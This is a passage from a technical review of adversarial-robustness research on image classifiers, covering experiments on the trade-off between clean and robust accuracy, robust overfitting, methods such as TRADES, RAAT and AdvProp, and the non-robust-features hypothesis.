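Before these experiments, some researchers had found adversarial examples on the manifold of a toy dataset, which seemed to contradict the idea that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Stutz (2022), in his doctoral thesis, treats on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples as two kinds of error that coexist. This could also explain some of the conflicting results about generalisation and robustness. Better generalisation should remove the errors an experimenter studies if they lie on the manifold, but errors off the manifold can remain however much test accuracy improves.

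Experiments with stronger generative models and larger colour images have since produced similar results. Training with on-manifold examples improved clean accuracy and resistance to on-manifold attacks, but ordinary attacks still succeeded. Adding pixel-space perturbations to the same training made the networks about as robust to ordinary attacks as standard adversarial training does. So one network can have both kinds of robustness, but each kind needs its own training examples.

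Stutz also concludes that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, and attributes the usual loss of clean accuracy to adversarial training needing more data. The experiments under standard training support this only in part. They show that generalisation can improve without making ordinary attacks more successful, but none of the improved networks was robust, so the experiments cannot show how full robustness would affect accuracy. Stutz adds that it remains largely unclear why adversarial examples exist, even though the manifold account is widely accepted. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but this does not explain why networks are so sensitive in those directions.

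### Robustness that arrives late in training

Longer training is another way to change generalisation without using attacks. Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly, do badly on new data for a long time, and then improve. Researchers call this grokking, or delayed generalisation. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, report a similar effect that they call delayed robustness. They trained networks on ordinary image data, including a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Robustness to adversarial examples appeared long after the networks had fitted the training data or begun to generalise.

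If the effect is real, test accuracy and robustness change at different times even within one training run. High test accuracy would then not be enough to make a network robust, but some other change during standard training could be enough.

Humayun and colleagues look for this change in the network's linear regions. Many networks divide the input space into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Local complexity is their term for the density of regions around an input. In their account, the network goes through a transition late in training, after which it behaves linearly around the training points and the arrangement of regions is robust.

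Although this seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that linear behaviour causes adversarial examples, the two are compatible if the slope also matters. The steeper a linear function is, the more a small perturbation changes its output. Fewer regions around a training point would make the network's behaviour there simpler, but would not by itself make the slope gentle.

Delayed robustness would be much stronger evidence if it persisted under AutoAttack. Long standard training tends to make a network extremely confident, which can leave PGD without a usable gradient, as in the defence that Croce and Hein broke.

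Nor does delayed generalisation itself happen in every network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports results for networks of three depths, with five runs each and a limit of 400,000 training steps:

| Depth | Runs with delayed generalisation | Mean delay in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 4 of 5 | 72,000 steps |
| 4 layers | 0 of 5 | none observed |
| 8 layers | 3 of 5 | 33,333 steps |

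The delays at depth 2 ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, so the mean is a poor guide to a typical run. The eight-layer networks also had residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. The difference between four and eight layers is therefore not an effect of depth alone. The runs that failed might have succeeded with more steps. These experiments measured test accuracy, not robustness, but they make it unlikely that long training reliably produces either within a practical time.

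### Robustness without training on attacks

Two recent projects tried to obtain robustness without adversarial training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, argue that networks with standard training are more robust than their final output shows. They recorded the values inside a network at each stage and averaged them over the training images of each class. For a new image, they compared the values at each stage with these class averages. If the image resembled no class closely enough, they treated it as adversarial and classified it by a vote among three middle stages. Otherwise they kept the network's prediction.

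They tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack's version of PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Standard training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20 | Comparison with class averages | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18 | Standard training | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-18 | Comparison with class averages | 80.01% | 46.10% |
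| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

The comparison with class averages suggests that the middle of the network keeps some information about the true class after an attack has changed the final answer. But it does not establish robustness, because Sun and colleagues made the adversarial examples to fool the network's own output, not the whole procedure with its detector and vote. An attacker who knew the procedure could target all of it, and such adaptive attacks have broken many earlier detectors. Sun and colleagues also used attacked images to set the detector's threshold and choose the middle stages, so the method relies on attacks, though not to train the weights. Even with these advantages, the procedure lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points.

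Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the training itself. Instead of adjusting all the weights together, they trained one layer at a time and then froze it. The loss for each layer has two parts:

loss = | d_F / d_B − α | + β · (classification loss)

Here d_F measures the distances between the layer's outputs for images of different classes, and d_B measures the distances for images of the same class. The number α is the target for their ratio, set slightly above 1, and β sets the weight of the classification loss. The aim is to keep the classes apart while making each class compact. The training does not use adversarial examples.

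The experiments used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images was similar to that of a normally trained network, but it fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger or random noise was added. Deeper layers were more robust than earlier ones.

Robustness changed while accuracy stayed about the same, as one would expect if robustness depends on something that clean accuracy does not determine. However, the main comparison used only random noise and FGSM, which is a weak attack. The tanh units in these networks can make gradients very small when their inputs are large. FGSM still takes a full-sized step when gradients are small, but the direction of that step can be unreliable. Until someone tests these networks with stronger attacks, it remains uncertain how much of the advantage is real.

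## Experiments that train for robustness and measure clean accuracy

In the reverse experiment, researchers train a network against attacks and then measure its accuracy on unaltered images. If robustness produces generalisation, clean accuracy should rise. At the perturbation budgets researchers usually choose, it falls, often by several percentage points. The size of the fall depends on the budget, the network and the amount of training data, and under some conditions clean accuracy rises slightly.

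### Clean accuracy as the budget grows

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained each of four ImageNet classifiers once with standard training and once at each of nine L2 budgets between 0.01 and 5. Every network started from random weights and trained for 90 epochs on the same learning-rate schedule, so only the budget differs within each row of the table. Each image has 150,528 colour values, so an L2 budget of 3, spread evenly, would shift each value by about 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

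| Network | Standard training | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 69.15% | 65.49% | 62.32% | 53.12% | 45.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 75.59% | 73.16% | 70.43% | 62.83% | 56.13% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 76.97% | 77.17% | 75.11% | 73.41% | 66.90% | 60.94% |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 77.91% | 77.77% | 76.52% | 75.51% | 69.67% | 65.20% |

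Up to a budget of 0.05, clean accuracy changes by less than 0.7 points in either direction. The largest gain is 0.29 points, for the double-width network at a budget of 0.03, but Salman and colleagues give no error range to show whether a gain this small is due to chance. Above 0.05, clean accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, and at a budget of 5 the ResNet-18 has lost 24 points.

Wider networks lose less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. At a budget of 1, the ResNet-18 loses 7.5 points and the widest network loses 2.4, which leaves it almost as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 with standard training. Making the ResNet-50 four times as wide adds 2.1 points after standard training but 9.1 points at a budget of 5. Networks of other designs follow the same pattern. At a budget of 3, DenseNet-161 loses 11 points, while ShuffleNet, a small network built for phones, loses 21.

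The L∞ results are similar. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 17.3 points for the ResNet-18, 11.9 for the ResNet-50 and 8.6 for the double-width version. All these networks used a recipe suited to standard training, and the attacks during training took only three steps. A recipe tuned for each budget might have reduced clean accuracy less.

Adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on the size of the training set. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, it produced lower clean accuracy than standard training. This suggests that adversarial examples act partly as data augmentation, which helps most when data are scarce.

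However, the loss of clean accuracy need not keep growing with more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a theoretical study of simple models under weak attacks, in which the gap in clean error between robust and standard training first widens, then narrows, and disappears with unlimited data. An experiment that uses only a moderate number of images could therefore end while the gap is still widening.

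### How TRADES sets the balance

The standard form of adversarial training has one loss, measured on attacked images, and no setting that says how much clean accuracy matters. Zhang and colleagues built such a setting into a method called TRADES. They started from the split of robust error into clean error and boundary error, and gave each part its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

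The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x, which trains the network to predict the correct label y. The second compares the network's output on x with its output on an attacked version x′. It is large when a permitted change can alter the prediction, so lowering it moves the decision boundary away from the training images. This term does not use the true label, so the attack searches for the permitted image whose output differs most from the output on x, even if the prediction on x is wrong.

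At the clean image the two outputs are identical, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first PGD step.

The weight 1/λ sets how heavily training penalises a change in prediction relative to an error on the clean image. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of 1/λ and attacked each trained network with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. The last column gives the boundary error, calculated from the two accuracies.

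| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight rises, each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3, about four points gained for each one lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 gains 6.0 points and loses 5.3. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

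The table shows results for only one architecture, one dataset and one training method. A larger network or more data could give a better pair of accuracies at every weight, so these figures do not establish that accuracy and robustness must conflict.

A later objection concerns images that the network misclassifies before any attack. If it classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, the second term rewards it for classifying every attacked version as a cat too. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes MART, a follow-up method that treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently. MART's benefit is uncertain. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. MART had 53.6% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, against 51.8% for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack both had 46.7% accuracy, and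 MART's clean accuracy was five points lower.

### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train deep networks for as long as their budget allows. Test accuracy tends to hold steady or improve even after a network has fitted every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training.

In one experiment, a wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was cut by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images jumped to its peak of 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

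The table gives their accuracies. "Peak" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy on test images, and "end" is the average of the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
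| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the first four rows, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls. For CIFAR-10 in L∞, boundary error grows from 29.3% to 38.0%, which accounts for the entire drop in robust accuracy. Clean and robust performance on new images can therefore move in opposite directions within a single training run, where the data, architecture and loss function are fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one produces the other.

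The ImageNet row is less reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released, and the final figures fluctuated by many points. Clean accuracy also fell sharply, so something besides robust overfitting may have gone wrong.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from when robust accuracy peaked. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and monitored robust accuracy on those, so that they could choose the peak without using the test set. With a smaller ResNet-18, the weights chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the weights that did best on it.

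Other remedies did no better on their own. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, cutout (blanking out part of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels). The best of these reached 51.2% at the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules delayed or reduced the decline but lowered the peak.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES had appeared much more robust than plain adversarial training, with 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its peak and reached 57.7% against the same attack. TRADES also showed robust overfitting when they ran it to the end, so much of its apparent advantage had come from stopping before that happened.

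Wang, Ye and colleagues retrained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES and with plain adversarial training, and kept the best checkpoint from each run. TRADES had 85.35% clean accuracy and 51.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for plain adversarial training. TRADES gained 0.9 points of robustness but lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy, so the two methods differ mainly in how they balance robustness and clean accuracy.

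It is still not fully clear why standard training shows no comparable fall. Network size does not explain the difference, because Rice and colleagues found the decline at every network width they tried. Wider networks were more robust, both at the peak and at the end of training. A larger network therefore improves robustness while longer training reduces it, although both give the network more freedom to fit the training data.

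A shortage of data is a plausible cause. Standard training requires the network to classify each training image correctly, whereas adversarial training requires it to classify every point in a small region around the image correctly. A network can learn to do this for its training images without learning a rule that also works around new ones. Theorems on sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, support this idea for some simple distributions.

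An experiment with extra images also supports it. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, robust accuracy no longer declined severely but fluctuated from epoch to epoch. The final epochs averaged 52.9%, but the best reached 59.8%, well above what early stopping achieved without the extra images.

Later researchers mostly tried to reduce robust overfitting through smoothing. One common method averages the network's weights over many training steps, so the final network depends less on the last few updates. Others perturb the weights during training, which connects robust overfitting to flatness. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 of a slightly different design, Wang, Ye and colleagues list weight averaging at 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack. ReBAT, a more recent method that also averages weights, reaches 82.09% and 50.72%. The gains are modest, and none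 of these methods comes close to the robust accuracy of networks trained on much more data.

### Extra images, synthetic images and scale

The extra images in that experiment came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), who introduced their method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Nobody had labelled the images for this task. The method, robust self-training, has three steps:

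1. Train a classifier on the labelled images with standard training.
2. Use it to label the extra images.
3. Train a new network against attacks on both sets.

Some of the new labels are wrong, but robustness to small changes depends mainly on the network giving the same answer for an image and slightly altered versions of it. The second term of TRADES trains for this consistency without using labels.

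Clean accuracy improved along with robustness. Carmon and colleagues' network had 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests. Zhang and colleagues' most robust TRADES network, trained without extra images, had 84.92% clean accuracy.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a possible reason. In linear regression without noise, robust self-training provably removes the conflict between clean and robust error. An accurate standard model labels the extra inputs, so a robust model that fits those labels has to agree with the standard model on ordinary inputs. Deep image classifiers do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the argument is only suggestive for them.

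The supply of real photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 is limited, so researchers turned to generated ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network on millions of images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The network reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so the gain needed no new photographs. Earlier adversarial training had therefore left useful information in the original 50,000 images unused.

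For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from these quantities. Earlier record networks turned out to have a poor balance between network size and data for the computation they used. A better balance gave 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

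The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some attacked images no longer looked like their original class. Those images violate the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the true label, so no classifier should be expected to give them their original label.

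Neither 90% figure is precise, because the human test was small and the predicted ceiling lies far beyond any network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The ceiling also applies only to robust accuracy. A classifier could be right on 99% of clean images and 90% of attacked ones, so a limit on robustness does not by itself imply a loss of clean accuracy.

The current top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is only slightly more robust than Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy is still about six points below that of the best standard classifier. The gap was more than 14 points for Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network, so more than half of it has closed.

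### Borderline images and Robust Alignment

Another group of methods keeps the data and network fixed and changes how training treats images near the decision boundary. Some researchers give these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack, while others weaken the attacks on them because strong attacks may distort the boundary.

Wang, Ye and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using weaker attacks on some images than on others. They called an image a boundary sample if the network classified it correctly but could be fooled by an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. When they weakened or removed the attacks on boundary samples and left the others at full strength, robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy could improve. When they instead weakened the attacks on all the other images, robustness dropped substantially.

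They explain this as a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation. On their account, full-strength attacks on boundary samples teach the network little that carries over to new images and only complicate the decision boundary, which harms clean accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that an image that fails at a tenth of the budget is very unlikely to survive the full budget, so giving up on it may lose little robust accuracy.

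Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) lowers the perturbation budget for boundary samples to a fixed fraction and adds a new term to the loss. To compute this term, RAAT makes two randomly altered copies of an image, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results pixel by pixel. The term trains the network to make its output on the blend match the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. This allows the internal representation to shift gradually as the perturbation grows, provided that the predicted class stays the same. Ordinary adversarial training instead trains the network to give a single hard label for every attacked version.

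The table gives their averages over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that asks the network for similar outputs on two attacked copies.

| Images and network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
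| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Plain adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Cons-AT | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT slightly improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it beats Cons-AT by 1.35 points under ten-step PGD and by 0.22 points under AutoAttack, and the latter is about the size of the variation between runs. A variant, RAAT++, was more robust under most attacks but had lower clean accuracy. When Wang, Ye and colleagues combined RAAT with ReBAT, it reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than ReBAT alone.

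RAAT recovers only a small part of the lost clean accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 scored about seven points higher with standard training than the same architecture does with RAAT.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) attribute the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to training one network for both goals. They instead train two copies, one on clean images and the other on attacked ones. A third network holds a running average of their weights, and the method periodically copies the average back to both copies. The paper reports a better balance than joint training gives. Some of the benefit may come from the averaging itself, which also helps methods that train only one network.

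### When training on attacks improves clean results

AdvProp is the best-known case of adversarial images raising clean accuracy on a large dataset. Xie and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. The method relies on a detail of batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so if a batch mixes them, the network normalises both with statistics that suit neither.

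AdvProp keeps one set of statistics for clean images and another for adversarial ones, but uses nearly all the same weights for both. At test time the network uses only the statistics for clean images. With this change, training on adversarial images raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points and also improved its accuracy on blurred and otherwise distorted images.

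Part of the usual loss in clean accuracy may therefore come from normalisation rather than from a conflict over what the network learns. But AdvProp uses weak attacks and is designed only to improve clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* points out that Xie and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy, so it is unclear whether the networks became robust. AdvProp is good evidence that attacked images can serve as data augmentation, but it does not show that a robust network can be more accurate than a standard one.

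Adversarial training can also help when a network moves to a new task. Salman and colleagues adapted their ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets, both by freezing the network and training only a new final layer and by continuing to train all the weights. For each dataset, they compared the best standard network with the best adversarially trained one.

| New task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, adversarial | All weights, standard | All weights, adversarial |
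|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

The frozen networks showed the larger gains, up to 21 points on CIFAR-100. When all the weights could change, the advantage shrank to three points or less, and on Flowers and Pets it disappeared. Salman and colleagues tried many budgets, so they had more adversarially trained networks than standard ones to choose from. They chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, which guards against picking a lucky run.

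The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet, although higher ImageNet accuracy usually predicts better transfer. To separate the effects of accuracy and robustness, Salman and colleagues compared six architectures trained with the same perturbation budget of 3. Across these networks, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning all the weights. Accuracy and robustness thus seem to help transfer separately, but a network with more of one usually has less of the other.

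The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other tasks. Image resolution explains much of the gap. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads every detail over many pixels, so a network that ignores small changes loses little. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, large budgets worked best on those too. Robustness may therefore help mostly on coarse images, while tasks that depend on fine detail may need a network that still responds to small differences.

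These experiments measured clean accuracy on the new task, not robustness. They show that adversarial training can produce features that generalise to other data, even though it lowers accuracy on the original data.

Both benefits are uncertain in current models. AdvProp and the transfer experiments used convolutional networks from around 2020, trained mostly on ImageNet alone. The best EfficientNet with AdvProp reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best standard classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached about 91%. If adversarial images help mainly by making up for scarce data, a network trained on far more data should gain less from them.

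### Inherent conflict or limited means

In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two explanations that researchers give for the usual loss of clean accuracy, and they regard the question as open. The first is that the task itself makes the loss unavoidable. Some patterns in natural images help predict the label but disappear under small perturbations, so a robust network has to ignore them and has less information to work with. The second is that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but current data, networks and training methods do not produce it.

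People are the usual example in favour of the second view, since they recognise objects accurately and small perturbations rarely fool them. The comparison is imperfect because attackers design these perturbations for networks, not for human vision. The example still makes it unlikely that good recognition requires fragile patterns, but it is compatible with robustness lowering clean accuracy by one or two points.

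The effect of network width is evidence that limited capacity causes part of the loss in clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues' four networks share the same images and budget, so if the task alone determined the loss, it should be about the same for each. At a budget of 1, however, the loss falls from 7.5 points to 2.4 as width increases. The results with unlabelled and generated images are evidence that limited data also contributes, and the small gains from RAAT and AdvProp suggest that training procedures do too.

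The loss of clean accuracy grows with the budget, which fits both readings, because a larger budget destroys more of the useful patterns and also gives the network a harder function to learn. The TRADES figures are also ambiguous, because they come from experiments with fixed data and architecture. More data will not always help. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention theoretical distributions in which extra data makes clean accuracy worse under adversarial training, mainly when the budget is very large.

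Limited data and network capacity probably explain most, but perhaps not all, of the drop in clean accuracy that researchers reported around 2019, because larger networks and more images have since removed much of it. If robustness and clean accuracy inherently conflict, the gap would eventually stop shrinking, however much data and capacity a network had. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the remaining gap is about six points. Testing whether it is inherent would require comparing the most robust network with a standard network that has the same architecture and was trained on the same synthetic images.

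## Experiments on which features networks use

A network may be both accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples because it relies on useful but fragile patterns in images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and tested it by changing the training images and training networks on them in the standard way.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

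Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

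E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label, but an attacker can remove that correlation by perturbing the input. Suppose two features have correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can lower either correlation by 0.5. The first feature's correlation drops to 0.3, so it is still robustly useful. The second's drops to −0.2, so it now points to the wrong class.

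Standard training favours both robust and non-robust features, because its loss depends only on unaltered images. If natural images contain many non-robust features, a network will be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if it has not overfitted.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same output as it gave for x. They gave the adjusted image x's label. Because the starting image was chosen independently of that label, any pattern the robust network does not use should no longer predict it.

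They trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they rebuilt the images from a standard network's features.

| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, L2 0.25 | Under PGD, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
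| Rebuilt from robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images produced some robustness, though far less than adversarial training did. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images. The method still requires training on attacks, because it uses an adversarially trained network to rebuild the images.

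These figures predate AutoAttack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment and measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 8.2% without data augmentation and 20.8% with random flips, crops and colour changes. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone do not make a network reliably robust. The conclusion is fair, but 18.9% is well above the 0% that standard training on the original images gives at this budget.

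### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough for good accuracy on clean images. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images with standard training.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and use PGD to change the image slightly until the network outputs that class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class.
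4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, every training image in step 4 looks mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues used random target classes in one version of the experiment. In the other, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

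| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned something true about the classes, and they can only have learned it from the perturbations. A perturbation that made the first network output "cat" must contain a pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats, because a new network that had learned only the first network's quirks would have failed on clean images. This is the main evidence that attacks reverse some of the features that give a network its clean accuracy.

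The result for fixed targets is stronger evidence than the higher figures for random targets, because an attack with random targets can leave faint robust features of the target class in the images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on provably robust features of the random-target images and reached 23.5% test accuracy, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. The same test on the fixed-target images gave 6.8%, which is below chance.

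Fixed targets also make the visible content misleading. A network that learned from the visible birds would label every bird a cat and score close to zero on the correct labels. The actual network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. It had learned mostly from what people can see, as their account predicts.

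Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace argues that this experiment and the earlier one with perturbed images are both forms of distillation, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned to another.

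In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that features pass from one network to the other, and say that this is their own hypothesis. They point out that a weak network's errors carry real information. For example, such a network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. Fixed targets prevent the labels from carrying this information, because each label depends only on the image's true class and not on anything in the image that resembles the target.

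### Adversarial examples without useful features

The experiments above used ordinary PGD attacks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a different attack to find out whether every adversarial example contains useful features. He attacked one ResNet-18 while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting weights, correct on the same image:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

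Here f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the true class and fᵢ the ten other networks. The first term moves the image x′ towards the target class for f. The second discourages changes that would also move it towards the target class for the other networks.

Nakkiran tested how often the examples also fooled a newly trained network. He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets.

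| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on new network | Accuracy after training, correct labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
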